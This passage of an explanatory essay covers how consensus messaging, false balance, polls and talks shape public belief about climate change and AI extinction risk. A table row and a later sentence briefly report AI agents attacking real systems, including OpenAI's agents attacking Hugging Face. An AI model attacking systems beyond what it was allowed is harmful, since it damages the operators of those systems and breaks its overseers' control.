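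Kahan has a better argument about the later steps. When he reanalysed the 2015 data, he found that people who had seen the message were not meaningfully more supportive of action than the control group. The original team replied that a message can work indirectly even when its total effect is too small to detect. That is possible, but it means the study could not settle the matter. Even if its 1,104 participants had been split into two equal groups, the study could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.17 or more, several times the size of those the 27-country study found for worry or support.

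Kahan has also argued that people can know what climate scientists think without agreeing with them. The results in the table fit this well. People learn from consensus messages that scientists agree, but most keep roughly the opinion they had.

### Balance and false balance

Many people at first underestimated the climate consensus because of how newspapers covered it. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of articles that ran in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Another 35 percent stressed the human contribution but still presented both sides. Reporters were following the rule of giving both sides equal weight, which works well for elections but here created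 false balance by making a few dissenters look like half the field. When Maxwell Boykoff extended the analysis to later years, he found that by 2005 coverage in American papers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

Such coverage can affect what readers believe. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63 percent did. Changes in how much agreement participants perceived shifted their own beliefs about climate change.

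Experts are divided on the risk of human extinction from AI, so giving space to both sides isn't false balance. But a televised debate between Hinton and LeCun would still mislead viewers by suggesting that researchers are either very alarmed or dismissive, when the typical survey answer is a low but not negligible probability. Reporters can avoid this by describing the spread of opinion and treating each claim separately.

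| Claim | Where experts stand | What fair coverage needs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause of global warming | Nearly unanimous | The evidence, with no obligation to find a dissenter |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The companies and outside investigators confirm it | The facts, plus the dispute about what they mean |
| AI could cause human extinction | Widely divided | The range of estimates, including the middle |
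| Governments should pause AI development | Divided over values as well as facts | People outside AI research too |

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and a *Washington Post* article called the danger "purely hypothetical". *Big bang, low bar* criticises both and argues, as its title suggests, that if the possible harm is enormous, even a modest chance of it deserves attention. This is a good reason to cover the risk, but not to make it sound more likely than most researchers think it is.

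### Frightening headlines

Researchers have tested how the public responds to warnings about AI, but apparently not to a message about how many AI experts agree. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this.

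Critics such as Kayser-Bril fear that talk of extinction distracts from problems like bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, participants who saw headlines about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but in a later, larger one they did not. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. However, the participants were ordinary people, and Kayser-Bril's main complaint is about politicians.

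Warnings of extinction may still be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Several of them work for campaign organisations, and they were studying what mobilises people, not whether the warnings are true.

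### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

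| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the study counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the smallest possible rise from 50 was to 70. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

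People who choose to attend an event about AI killing everyone may be unusually open to Soares's argument or already agree with him. Those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with the speaker. Respondents also had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates.

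Among the 15 audience members who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Field found that AI researchers who knew least about safety ideas were the least worried, but in this audience, estimates before the talk did not differ significantly by familiarity. Ten experts are far too few to draw conclusions from, though an argument would plausibly have the most effect on people hearing it for the first time.

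The talk also tested arguments rather than a claim about consensus. People can examine the reasons they hear in an hour of discussion, but to accept a percentage they have to trust the people behind it.

### How worried Americans already are

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans already believed that AI might be dangerous. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 47 percent wanted American companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only 8 percent thought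 AI was developing too slowly.

These polls came soon after Coxon's resignation, but much of the concern is older. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. The rise coincided with both the arrival of ChatGPT and the first widely publicised expert warnings, so nobody can tell how much the warnings contributed.

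People are more likely to cite AI as an extinction risk when a pollster mentions it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction. Nine percent named AI and 58 percent named climate change. When YouGov offered a list of causes the year before, about 17 percent picked AI.

Concern about AI is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity in 2023. The share has since risen to 61 percent among liberals but is almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very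 serious in September 2026. If this continues, Kahan's objection will matter more for AI than it did in 2023, because people will increasingly hear warnings as political signals.

The messenger may also matter. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 24 percent of Americans said they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Warnings from Altman or Amodei may therefore persuade fewer people than the same warnings from university researchers.

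### When a claimed consensus turns out to be contested

In February 2020 *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Many journalists took it to mean that scientists had ruled out a laboratory accident. In May 2021, 18 other scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident were both still viable explanations. The next month *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure of interests from Peter Daszak, who had organised the first statement and whose organisation had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The virus may well have a natural origin, but people who had relied on the statement had reason to feel misled.

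The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023. Arguments over masks, vaccines and school closures surely contributed, so nobody can say how much of the drop the *Lancet* statement caused. The statement does show that critics can discredit an overstated consensus by finding respected scientists who never shared it, without having to disprove the underlying claim.

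Critics can easily answer the claim that AI experts agree about extinction by naming LeCun and Ng, who dispute it. When critics challenge the 97 percent figure, climate campaigners can cite several other studies with similar results. AI campaigners would have to make a weaker claim, and listeners might then also doubt the better-supported reports of models attacking real systems.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do little damage to trust. In experiments published in 2020, psychologists gave more than 5,000 people figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a range of uncertainty. People trusted the numbers only slightly less when a range was included.

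### What to say about AI experts

An accurate and informative statement might read:

AI researchers disagree about whether AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. In the largest survey, from 2023, the typical answer was a 5 percent chance, and nearly half of those asked the question gave at least 10 percent.

It begins with the disagreement, so a critic who mentions LeCun adds nothing new. It uses numbers, which people take in better than vague words, and it gives a date so that readers know the answers are old. A longer version should add that only about 15 percent of the researchers replied.

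This statement may calm people down. The 97 percent message works because people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, but many people may overestimate how alarmed AI researchers are. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was around 15 percent, three times the researchers' figure, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. People who gave high estimates might lower them on learning what researchers think, while those who had never taken the idea seriously might raise theirs.

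Researchers could test this by showing one group the accurate statement, another the claim that "experts agree AI could wipe us out", and a third neither. After measuring everyone's beliefs, they would show all three groups an article about experts who disagree, then ask how much they trust AI researchers. The study would need about 6,300 people per group to detect an effect as small as the one on climate worry, but far fewer to detect a large loss of trust.
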